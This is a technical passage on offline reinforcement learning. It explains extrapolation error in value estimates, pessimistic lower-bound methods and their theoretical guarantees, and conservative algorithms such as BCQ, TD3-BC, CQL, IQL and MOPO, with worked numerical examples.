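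The passive agent generally learned poorly. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the recorded states on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took and less similar for the others. In about 12 of the 57 games, some of the passive agent's estimates were far too high and kept rising.

To test whether bootstrapping was the cause, Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent the active agent's own targets. The passive agent stopped overestimating but still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest of four games. They then copied a trained agent, including its weights, and trained the copy on new data from the original, whose policy was now fixed. The copy initially played as well as the original, but its performance declined rapidly in all but the easiest games.

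In the most telling version of this test, the copy learned to predict the actual returns of the recorded play, as in ordinary supervised learning, with no bootstrapping or maximum in training. Its error on the recorded play fell as expected, but its own play collapsed because its values for rarely taken actions were wrong and it chose among all actions by value. Extrapolation error can therefore arise without bootstrapping, though bootstrapping amplifies it. A developer who tested such a critic only on recorded play would see it improve while the agent got worse.

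Several changes to the data narrowed the gap between the agents:

- The passive agent did better, relative to the active one, when the active agent took more random actions. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, since it adds no new actions to the data.
- A larger store of past data mostly delayed the passive agent's decline.
- Replacing 10% to 20% of the passive agent's data with its own experience helped a lot, and replacing half closed the gap completely.

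More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so its poor play was not due to too little training. The network's freedom to extrapolate also mattered. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer with the active agent and trained only that layer, it played as well as the active agent. Teaching it the active network's values for every action, including those the active agent did not take, also greatly reduced the gap between the two agents, though a gap remained in some games.

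Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed set of data unless something constrains it. This may be too strong. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* cites a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects from about 500,000 recorded attempts, although further practice still improved it considerably. A robot that has tried many grasps on many objects leaves fewer gaps in its data than an agent that keeps repeating the same moves.

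### Why the estimates rise outside the data

The way neural networks extrapolate makes large errors likely. Many networks use ReLU units, which output 0 for a negative input and pass a positive one on unchanged. A network of such units is a function made of linear pieces. Training fits these pieces to the data, but far outside the data the last piece continues in a straight line. Suppose a robot's dataset contains forces only up to 0.5, and stronger pushes within that range always did better. The network may then predict even higher values all the way to the maximum force of 1, although the robot would fall over at 0.6.

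Estimates can also decrease as actions move away from the data, but an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will find any direction in which they increase. To keep the agent near the data, the estimates would have to decrease in every direction. In a robot with many joints, estimates that increase along a single joint's range can be enough to lead the agent away from the data.

*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) trained a critic only on the recorded pairs in each of several datasets, then found the actions the critic rated highest. The table gives the average size of those actions as a fraction of the largest possible size.

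| Dataset | Recorded actions | Highest-rated actions | Highest-rated actions, with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopping robot | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Robot hand with a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Four-legged robot, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Layer normalization is a common way to stabilize a network. For each input, it takes the outputs $h$ of a layer, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

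$$\hat h = \frac{h - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} \odot \eta + \beta,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are learned adjustments. Because the normalized outputs have a limited size, the network's weights set a ceiling on the value it can predict. This prevents runaway estimates, but the highest value can still lie at the edge of the possible actions. The table bears this out, since layer normalization hardly changed the size of the chosen actions.

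The paper's remedy makes the estimates decrease for actions outside the data. One part of it multiplies all rewards by a large constant $c$ and keeps layer normalization. A staircase of five equal steps can follow the line $y = x$ between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.2, but for $y = 5x$ the error grows to 1 unless the steps become finer. Larger rewards similarly push the network to make finer distinctions between actions, so raising the value of a recorded action has less effect on actions outside the data. Layer normalization is necessary because it stops the network from stretching its internal scale instead.

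The other part trains the critic on actions that the robot could never perform, with forces hundreds of times beyond its limits. It assigns them the lowest possible value, $Q_{\min} = c\, r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\min}$ is the smallest reward. The full loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q(s,a) - \text{target})^2\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{impossible } a}\big[(Q(s,a) - Q_{\min})^2\big],$$

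where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The distant low values tilt the estimates downwards at the edge of the data. The penalized actions have to be far away, because performance suffered when they lay close to the possible ones.

The combined algorithm, PARS, averaged 81.6 on eight maze datasets, compared with 20.5 for the algorithm it builds on. The best earlier general-purpose methods in the comparison averaged 60.6, and the best one designed for reaching distant goals averaged 75.3. On twelve datasets of simpler movement tasks, PARS averaged 77.3, only one point above the best earlier method. PARS also uses several critics, but separate tests showed that reward scaling with layer normalization improved results and that adding the penalty improved them further. The penalty made little difference to an algorithm whose targets never use untried actions, which is consistent with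 the penalty working by correcting targets that do.

PARS makes the choice of action safer without making the estimates more accurate. In the paper's toy example, the true value keeps rising outside the data, so the lower estimates are further from the truth there. Its penalty also targets actions beyond the range of the data. In the junction example described earlier, the untried middle road lies between two recorded ones, so lowering values at the far edges may leave the middle road's estimate too high. A coding agent's edits have no obvious scale of size, so it is unclear what an edit beyond the limits would be.

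### Untried actions and new states

An untried action in a known state can do harm during training, before the agent has acted, while an unfamiliar state usually does harm only when the agent reaches it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* explains that the algorithms discussed here compute their targets only at recorded states, so a state missing from the data cannot corrupt those targets. A recording that stops early is an exception, because it includes a final state but no action taken from it. The divergence proof by Gulcehre and colleagues uses such a state.

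Keeping a policy close to the recorded behaviour limits both problems, but it is hard to guarantee that the agent will stay near the recorded states. If the policy differs from the recorded one by at most $\epsilon$ in each state, measured by a standard distance between probability distributions, the difference in the states they visit is bounded by a quantity proportional to $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 10,000. The bound is very loose in practice, but small deviations can still add up over a long task.

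Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that agents trained offline often perform nearly optimally in states like those in the data but lose most of their performance in new ones. Using the critic to adjust the policy in those new states during use improved results, so the critic's estimates there must have contained some useful information that the policy had not learned to act on. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) instead lowers the values of unseen states so that the agent avoids them or returns to familiar ones, and reports better results than methods that treat only unseen actions. This protects the agent when the critic is wrong about a new state, but it can also steer the agent away from a good one.

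An agent that keeps learning while in use can correct its value estimates in new states, but it may get worse first. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) explains that the agent's early updates in those states rely on very inaccurate values and can destroy a good policy. The danger is greater when the data come from a single policy, because they cover a narrow range of situations that the agent easily leaves. With PARS, 300,000 steps of further practice raised the average maze score from 81.6 to 95.2, but learning became unstable in tests that dropped the penalty on impossible actions during this practice.

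## Pessimism as acting on a lower bound

An agent that cannot try an action can still allow for how little it knows about it. Pessimism means choosing the action with the highest lower bound on its value instead of the highest estimate. If $\hat q_a$ is the estimate for action $a$ and $b_a$ is a penalty for uncertainty, a pessimistic agent chooses

$$\arg\max_a\,(\hat q_a - b_a).$$

The penalty should be large enough that the true value is very likely to lie above $\hat q_a - b_a$. If the agent has records of $n$ independent tries of an action, with outcomes between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality supplies such a penalty. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true average is no lower than

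$$\hat q_a - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose one kind of repair succeeded 600 times in 1,000 and another succeeded 3 times in 3. For a 95% bound ($\delta = 0.05$), the penalties are 0.04 and 0.71, so the lower bounds are about 0.56 and 0.29. A pessimistic agent therefore chooses the first repair, while an agent that compares success rates chooses the second. If the second repair had succeeded 8 times in 8, its lower bound would be 0.57, and the pessimistic agent would choose it instead.

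Each of these bounds can fail 5% of the time, and an agent that compares many actions needs them all to hold at once. The usual remedy is to divide $\delta$ by the number of actions. With ten actions, the two lower bounds fall to 0.55 and 0.06.

An agent that can explore often does the opposite and adds a bonus for uncertainty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the bonus leads the agent to collect informative data, which an agent with a fixed dataset cannot do. The drawback of pessimism is that the agent may avoid the best action if the dataset covers it poorly.

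### How the penalty limits regret

Regret is the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the agent learned. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split it into three parts. For a single decision, let $*$ be the best action and $c$ the chosen one. Then

$$q_* - q_c = (q_* - \hat q_*) + (\hat q_* - \hat q_c) + (\hat q_c - q_c).$$

The first part is how far the agent underrates the best action, and the last is how far it overrates the action it chose. The middle part cannot be positive if the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. If the two repairs really work 60% and 50% of the time, an agent that trusts the three successes has a regret of $0 - 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.1$.

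The best action does not depend on the data, so the first part averages zero when the estimates are unbiased. The penalty removes the last part, which tends to be positive because of maximization bias.

The same split applies to longer tasks, with the errors added up over the steps. Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step $h$ it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state, subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$, and picks the action with the highest result. Their proof needs three premises:

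1. The data come from the environment in which the agent will act. Whoever collected them could choose actions in any way, but rewards and next states must follow the same probabilities.
2. With high probability, the penalty is at least as large as the error in the unpenalized estimate for every state, action and step at once. The error here is the one that arises at that step, given the agent's own value for the next state.
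3. The agent always takes the action with the highest penalized estimate.

The second premise ensures that no step adds an overestimate. It also limits the underestimate at each step to $2\Gamma_h$, because the original estimate can be too low by $\Gamma_h$ and the agent then subtracts $\Gamma_h$ again. The part of the regret that comes from overrating the learned policy is therefore zero or negative. The third premise does the same for the middle part. Only the underestimation along the best policy $\pi^*$ remains, so

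$$\text{regret} \;\le\; 2\sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

Under the same premises, the pessimistic value is a lower bound on the learned policy's average performance. But it can be a poor estimate of the chance of success. On a 50-step task with a penalty of 0.01 at each step, the value can be too low by as much as 1, so an agent that is nearly certain to succeed might report a probability near 0.

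### Why the data need to cover only a good policy

The bound includes penalties only for the states and actions that the best policy visits. In the repair example, the penalty can be made large enough to guard against underestimates too, and to hold for both actions at once. It is then 0.047 for the repair with 1,000 tries and 0.85 for the one with three. If the first repair is really the better one, the regret is at most 0.09, however little the agent knows about the second. If the second is better, the bound is 1.7, which guarantees nothing because regret cannot exceed 1.

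The agent does not need to know in advance which policy is best, and it can do better than the policy that produced the data. If that policy usually made a poor choice but made a good one often enough for the data to cover it well, the agent can learn to make the good one every time. Jin and colleagues prove that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable. In the class of environments they study most closely, every algorithm has a bad case in which its regret is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best policy, ignoring the scaling factor in their penalty.

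Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, put a number on coverage. For a policy $\pi$, let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its discounted time that it spends on a pair of state and action, and $\mu(s,a)$ the pair's share of the data distribution. The coverage coefficient is

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

and $C^*$ is its value for the best policy. Suppose there are 100 actions and a single decision. If the best action makes up half the data and the other 99 share the rest equally, $C^* = 2$, but the coefficient for any other action is 198. If one action never appears, its coefficient is infinite, while $C^*$ is still 2. Many earlier guarantees required a limit on the coefficient of every policy.

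For a single decision, the paper proves that the regret of the pessimistic rule is at most of the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ for $N$ records, ignoring logarithmic factors. Choosing the action with the highest average reward has no such guarantee. In the paper's example, the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the others give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the data contain one try of each of 20 inferior actions, there is a 99.7% chance that at least one of them gave 1. The agent then chooses such an action and gets 0.25 less on average than the best action would give, even if the data contain thousands of records of the best action.

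When the best action makes up more than half the records in such data, copying the most frequent action works better than pessimism. With 100 records, of which 80% are expected to show the best action, the bound on the regret from copying is about two in ten billion. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty is optimal both for data like these and for data in which the best action is rarer. This result applies only to problems with one state. With two or more states and one decision in each, the pessimistic rule is optimal over the whole range, up to logarithmic factors, and they conjecture the same for longer tasks.

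Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, start from the asymmetry between the two kinds of error. An agent does well if it does not badly underrate at least one good policy and does not badly overrate any policy at all. Their version has a dial $\alpha$, from 0 for no pessimism to 1 for the full penalty. If $u_*$ is the uncertainty about the best policy and $u_{\max}$ is the largest uncertainty about any policy, the regret is at most

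$$(1+\alpha)\,u_* + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\max}.$$

With $u_* = 0.05$ and $u_{\max} = 0.8$, the bound falls from 0.85 without pessimism to 0.475 with half the penalty and 0.10 with the full penalty. The bound is always lowest with the full penalty, because $u_*$ cannot exceed $u_{\max}$. But it limits only the worst case, and Buckman and colleagues expect an intermediate penalty to work best in general.

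### Optimism can have the same worst case

These results show that pessimism is good under certain conditions, but not that it beats the alternatives. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared it with optimism and with a neutral choice of the highest average. In their setting there is a single decision, and the agent has $n_i$ records of action $i$. It chooses the highest value of

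$$\hat q_i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where a negative $\alpha$ makes it pessimistic and a positive one optimistic. (This $\alpha$ is not Buckman and colleagues' dial.) For every $\alpha$ within the usual confidence range, the worst-case regret is of the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of records for the least-tried action. No rule can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. The least-tried action might be the best one, which a pessimistic agent would miss, or a bad one that an optimistic agent would choose.

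Pessimism and optimism have equal worst cases but can perform differently on a given problem. Pessimism does well when the data contain many records of some good actions and few of the rest, while optimism does better when only bad actions have many records. Suppose there are ten actions, and a random five have unlimited records while the others have one each. Xiao and colleagues' regret bound is then lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 99.6% of cases. In their simulations of actual regret, pessimism also won more often as the number of actions grew. This supports pessimism as a default, although real datasets are not random selections. Logs from a weak coding agent, for example, might contain thousands of poor repairs and hardly any good ones.

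Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule is close to the best on every problem. If a rule does well on one problem, there is another where its regret is larger than an alternative's by an arbitrarily large factor. To justify pessimism, they had to switch to a criterion that divides regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value. By that measure, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the optimistic and neutral rules can be arbitrarily worse.

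This is compatible with Jin and colleagues' result, which also compares regret with the uncertainty along the best policy. Whether that is the right comparison remains an open question. It allows an agent to miss a good action that rarely appears in the data. That is reasonable if the data usually include a good action, but in an unfamiliar state they may not, so the agent can meet the standard and still do badly.

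Buckman and colleagues argue that pessimism is preferable in practice because most real tasks have many bad policies and few good ones, so a policy that looks good only because of a lucky error is probably bad. In their experiments on four small video games, the pessimistic agent generally copied good data well and improved somewhat on more random data. In the game Freeway, however, it barely improved on copying, while the neutral agent played almost optimally when the data were moderately random.

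### When good coverage is not enough

In a large environment, an agent cannot keep separate counts for every state. One alternative is to reweight whole recorded runs by how likely the new policy was to produce them. This needs no critic, but *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) shows why it fails on long tasks. If the data come from random choices between two actions and the new policy always takes the first, only one run in $2^H$ matches the new policy for $H$ steps, which is about one in a million for 20 steps.

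The agent therefore has to generalize from recorded states by choosing from a set of candidate value functions, such as all those a given neural network can represent. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation* that the number of samples needed can grow with the number of states, even when the data have good coverage and the set contains the right function. In their construction, the data cover every policy with a coefficient of at most 16, and there are only two candidates, which include the true value function of every policy. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

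The difficulty comes from states in the data that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations, and the agent cannot tell them apart from reachable ones. Foster and colleagues also consider data that come only from actual policies. In that case, the number of samples must grow as a power of the number of states, or else exponentially in either the coverage coefficient or the effective length of the task.

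Zanette (2020) gave the agent even more help in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*. The true value function is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the agent sees exact rewards and transition probabilities, and the dataset is the best that anyone could specify in advance. Some problems still require about $(1/(1-\gamma))^d$ data points, which is $10^{20}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten features.

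Bootstrapping is the cause, as a small example shows. Suppose the value of a state is $\theta$ times a single feature. A recorded state has the feature 0.9, the next state has the feature 1, the reward is 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The Bellman equation then requires

$$0.9\,\theta = 0 + 0.9 \times 1 \times \theta,$$

which is true for every $\theta$. Unlimited exact records of this step reveal nothing about the value. Some of Zanette's hard problems are easy for an agent that can explore, because it can use what it has seen to find the small region where the data are informative.

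These impossibility results apply to every offline algorithm, so they don't favor optimism. They also don't contradict Jin and colleagues, whose theorem assumes a valid penalty. If such a penalty were small along the best policy in Foster and colleagues' problems, the theorem would guarantee small regret, which Foster and colleagues proved impossible without many samples. Without many samples, any valid penalty must therefore be large along that policy, even though coverage is good.

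Many positive results also assume Bellman completeness, meaning that applying the Bellman equation to any candidate function gives another function in the candidate set. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer set can violate this assumption more severely, so a larger network does not necessarily help.

Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that even completeness is not enough when the data cover only the best policy. In their construction, the agent first chooses between two actions with almost equal rewards. One leads to a place where the recorded action gives a reward of 1. The other leads to a place where one of two untried actions gives a reward of 1, but the data do not show which. Both places have a value of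 1 for an agent that knows what to do, so the agent can estimate their values accurately and still not know which first action is safe. To find out, it would have to detect the tiny difference between the first rewards, or have enough data to trace where each action leads through a very large number of intermediate states.

Liu and colleagues separate the error in estimating values from the difficulty of choosing a safe policy given the remaining uncertainty. Learning is possible if both are small. A clear gap between the best and second-best actions or a penalty for departing from a reference policy can make the choice easier. With the penalty, they show that halving the acceptable regret requires about four times as much data, rather than the sixteen times in an earlier analysis. Their framework also gives the first such analysis of conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic algorithm,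 for environments too large to list every state.

### The penalty must be at least as large as the error

All the guarantees for pessimism depend on a penalty at least as large as the true error. Hoeffding's inequality provides such a penalty for an action with many independent records. For an action with no records, the only penalty that is safe without further assumptions is the whole range of possible values. If every action in a state is untried, every success probability has a lower bound of 0, so pessimism gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

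A smaller penalty requires an assumption about how values outside the data relate to values inside it. Jin and colleagues obtain one by assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. With a single feature $x$, their penalty is

$$\Gamma(x) = \frac{\beta\,|x|}{\sqrt{1 + \sum_i x_i^2}},$$

where the $x_i$ are the recorded values and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. Suppose $x$ is the force of a robot's push, and 10,000 records all have a force of 0.5. The penalty is $0.01\beta$ at 0.5 and $0.02\beta$ at the maximum force of 1, although the robot has never pushed that hard. If the reward really is linear, this is correct, because the records fix the slope of the line. If the robot falls over at 0.6, the error at full force can be far larger than the penalty, and records at 0.5 cannot reveal this.

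The problem is harder for neural networks. Buckman and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the only valid uncertainty measure anyone could compute for them was the trivial one, the largest possible return. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, that is 100. Using it effectively penalizes every departure from the recorded policy, even with unlimited data, so the agent may never reach the best policy. Many practical methods instead use the disagreement among several critics, but the critics can agree and all be wrong.

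A penalty that is usually large enough still leaves maximization bias, because the agent favors actions whose penalties are too small. Suppose it compares a familiar action with 100 unfamiliar ones, and each unfamiliar action's penalty independently has a 99% chance of covering its error. The chance that at least one penalty is too small is 63%. For a single decision, any overestimate of the chosen action that remains after the penalty adds to the bound on regret.

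The data can also be plentiful but come from the wrong environment. If the repair that succeeded 600 times in 1,000 works only 30% of the time in a new repository, the old lower bound of 0.56 is too high. More records from the old repositories would raise the bound closer to 0.6. A coding agent could avoid this by treating the new repository as a separate state with no records, but then the safe lower bound is 0 again.

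Some recent work examines whether large penalties prevent agents from generalizing at all. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) points to evidence that agents generalize better when their data cover more states and actions, and suggests that pessimism may do harm by keeping agents near the data. It instead takes a Bayesian approach, in which an agent keeps a probability distribution over models of the environment and looks for a policy that does well under that distribution. Where the data provide no information, however, the distribution depends on the prior, so this approach replaces an assumption about the penalty with one about the prior.

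*Generalization in offline RL* (2026) argues that the pattern of the penalties matters more than their size. In a reaching task that is unchanged by rotation, two situations that differ only by a rotation should have the same value. The paper proves that an agent can generalize optimally to new situations, even with arbitrarily large penalties, if pessimistic learning respects such symmetries. Penalties based on the data can break the symmetry, for instance if most of the recorded targets lie to the left. In the paper's experiments on such a task, the most effective remedy was to train the agent to give consistent outputs for rotated copies of a situation. This requires knowing the symmetry in advance, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a coding agent in a new repository.

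A developer can test a penalty by holding back some tasks from training and checking how often the penalty is at least as large as the error on them. If those tasks come from the same source as the training data, this tests the penalty only in familiar states. Holding back whole repositories is a better test, but the result applies to a new repository only if it differs from the training data in ways similar to how the held-back ones do.

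## Conservative methods for learning from fixed data

Nobody has found a penalty that is both small and guaranteed to be at least as large as a neural network's error, so researchers have built algorithms that limit the damage from untried actions in other ways. An agent can stay close to the recorded actions, lower its value estimates for all other actions, learn without ever evaluating those other actions, or practise in a learned model of the environment with a penalty for uncertainty.

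### Staying near the recorded actions

BCQ, short for batch-constrained deep Q-learning, comes from the paper in which Fujimoto and colleagues described extrapolation error. In an environment small enough to list every state, it changes one thing in Q-learning. The maximum in the target covers only the actions that the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ contains for the next state:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \,:\, (s',a') \in \mathcal{D}} Q(s',a').$$

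In the earlier example, an untried action $b$ raised the estimate for $a$ from 0 to 9.9. This rule leaves $b$ out, so the estimate stays at 0. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in an environment without randomness, the rule finds the best policy that uses only recorded steps, if every run is recorded to its end. From any state in the data, that policy does at least as well as the recorded one, and it can do better by joining pieces of different runs. For example, one coding run might find a fault quickly but botch the repair, while another reaches the same state slowly but repairs the fault. The agent can learn the quick search from the first and the good repair from the second.

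A robot's exact state almost never recurs, so the full algorithm replaces the list of recorded actions with a generative model, a network that learns to imitate them. BCQ then chooses an action in three steps:

1. The generative model proposes $n$ actions for the current state.
2. Another network shifts each proposal by at most $\Phi$ towards a higher estimated value.
3. A critic rates the shifted proposals, and the agent takes the one with the highest rating.

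With $n = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$, the agent simply copies the data. As both grow, BCQ turns back into ordinary Q-learning. For its targets it uses two critics and gives more weight to the lower one:

$$r + \gamma \max_{i}\Big[\lambda \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i) + (1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a_i)\Big].$$

If the critics estimate 0.5 and 0.9 and $\lambda = 0.75$, the combined value is 0.6. Their estimates tend to differ more where data are sparse, so giving the lower one more weight favours actions that lead back to recorded states.

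Fujimoto and colleagues ran BCQ on their three tests of learning from another agent's data and added a fourth. The fourth used 100,000 steps from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had noise added to its other actions. BCQ was the only algorithm that matched or beat the data-collecting agent in every test, and its value estimates stayed stable. Behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning of the recorded actions, did better with clean expert data but poorly with the noisy data.

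TD3-BC gets a similar effect with much less machinery. It keeps the TD3 algorithm and adds a cloning term to the actor's objective. In the form given by Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, the actor maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,w\,\frac{Q(s,\pi(s))}{\text{mean }|Q|} - \big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2\right],$$

where $w$ is usually between 1 and 4. Dividing by the average size of the estimates keeps the balance between the two terms the same across tasks. Take the robot from the earlier example, which falls over if it pushes with a force above 0.6. Suppose the recorded force is 0.5 and the rescaled estimate rises by 0.4 per unit of force. The actor then settles on $0.5 + 0.2w$, which is 0.7 for $w = 1$, so the robot falls. For $w = 4$ it would be 1.3, beyond the robot's limit. A small enough $w$ keeps the robot upright, but nothing in the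 data reveals how small that is.

ReBRAC, a later version, also subtracts a separately weighted cloning penalty in the critic's targets and adds deeper networks and layer normalization. In all these methods, the cloning term gives bad recorded actions the same weight as good ones.

### Pushing down the values of untried actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the policy free and changed the critic instead. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the share of the records in state $s$ that show action $a$, and let $y(s,a)$ be the usual bootstrapped target for the policy $\pi$. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) trains the critic by minimizing

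$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big].$$

The first term lowers the values of actions that the policy would choose, and the second raises the values of recorded actions. The third is the ordinary training loss, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the first two.

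To see why this gives a lower bound, suppose the critic is a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q(s,a)$ to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right).$$

An action that the policy takes more often than the data do ends up below its target, and one that it takes less often ends up above. Averaging over the policy's own actions gives

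$$\hat V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[y(s,a)\big] - \alpha \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\beta(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

The sum cannot be negative, so each update lowers the policy's estimated value or leaves it unchanged. Bootstrapping carries the reductions back to earlier states, and the final estimate is at or below the policy's true value.

Suppose the recorded agent chose repair A 80% of the time and repair B 20%, the new policy chooses each half the time, and each repair works half the time. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and exact targets, CQL estimates 0.54 for A, 0.35 for B, and 0.44 for the policy. The policy's estimate is below its true value of 0.5, as guaranteed, even though CQL overestimates repair A. Kumar and colleagues also consider a version without the second term, which underestimates every action. They prefer the version with the second term, despite its weaker guarantee,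 because its estimates are closer to the true values.

The bound applies to the policy's average over its own actions, in states that the data contain. It holds only if $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error in targets computed from finite data. The penalty's reduction of that average shrinks to zero as the policy approaches the recorded behaviour, so the required $\alpha$ grows without limit. The proof also assumes that every action appears in every recorded state. In a table, if an action has no records in a state, no training loss counteracts the penalty, which lowers the action's value indefinitely. In a neural network, the estimates for different actions share weights, which stops this decline but means the simple formula no longer applies. Kumar and colleagues extend the bound to linear critics and some neural networks, but leave a full analysis of deep ones open.

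In practice, CQL replaces the first term with $\log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a)$, a smooth version of the maximum. If three actions have estimates of 1, 1 and 5, about 96% of the downward push falls on the third. Training therefore lowers the estimate of whichever action currently has the highest one, unless that action appears in the data often enough to push its estimate back up.

Kumar and colleagues compared predicted values with actual returns on three datasets from the hopping robot. CQL's predictions were too low by 43, 11 and 7. Those of a CQL variant that bounds the value of every action were too low by 151, 23 and 157. Those of an older method that only keeps the policy near the data were too high by 66, 1,399 and 4. As training on expert data went on, the older method increasingly rated some random actions above the recorded ones, and its performance eventually fell. CQL mostly rated the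 recorded actions higher.

### Learning only from recorded actions

If the critic never evaluates untried actions, its errors about them cannot enter its training targets. The simplest way to ensure this is to learn the value of the recorded behaviour, computing each target from the action that the recorded agent took next. Gulcehre and colleagues do this throughout training and improve on the recorded behaviour only once, when the agent starts to act and chooses the action with the highest estimated value. The agent can still choose untried actions at that point, and in the Atari experiments described earlier this was enough to make an agent's play collapse. Gulcehre and colleagues therefore add a loss that trains the critic to rank recorded actions above all others by some margin, with more weight on successful runs.

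Implicit Q-learning (IQL) goes further and estimates the value of the best recorded action, without computing a maximum. It trains two functions, whose losses Park and colleagues write as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell_\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\big],$$

where $\ell_\tau$ is the expectile loss:

$$\ell_\tau(x) = \begin{cases}\tau x^2 & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)\,x^2 & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

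With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is ordinary squared error, and $V(s)$ is the average value of the recorded actions. With a higher $\tau$, the loss penalizes $V$ more for being below $Q$ than for being above it, so $V$ moves towards the value of the best recorded action. If one recorded repair in ten has a value of 1 and the rest have a value of 0, $V$ is 0.1 for $\tau = 0.5$, 0.5 for $\tau = 0.9$ and 0.92 for $\tau = 0.99$.

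IQL uses two functions to distinguish good actions from lucky outcomes. $Q$ averages over the outcomes of each action, and $V$ then uses those averages to estimate the value of the best recorded action. Applying an expectile loss directly to the outcomes would overvalue a repair because of its luckiest run. With only one or two records per action, however, $Q$ still partly reflects luck, and $V$ gives more weight to the estimates that luck has inflated. IQL removes extrapolation error from the targets but keeps some maximization bias among the recorded actions.

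IQL usually trains its policy with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates each recorded action with a weight of $e^{\eta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$. With $\eta = 3$, an action 0.5 better than the state's value gets a weight of 4.5, and one 0.5 worse gets 0.22. The policy can still produce an untried action. Park and colleagues note that its actions lie within the range spanned by the recorded ones, but that range can include actions nobody tried. In the earlier junction example, the untried middle road lies between two recorded roads, so a policy that outputs a single average direction could take it.

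### Penalizing an uncertain model

MOPO, short for model-based offline policy optimization, uses the data to learn how the environment behaves. It trains several networks to predict the next state and the reward. Starting from a recorded state, the agent acts inside this learned model for a few steps, and a standard actor-critic algorithm trains on the results. If the networks disagree about the next state, MOPO lowers the reward:

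$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \eta\,u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ measures the disagreement and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A step with a predicted reward of 1 and a disagreement of 0.3 is worth 0.4 if $\eta = 2$. The critic thus learns to avoid actions that lead where the model is unsure. Disagreement among networks does not guarantee that the penalty covers the model's errors, so the value inside the model need not be a lower bound.

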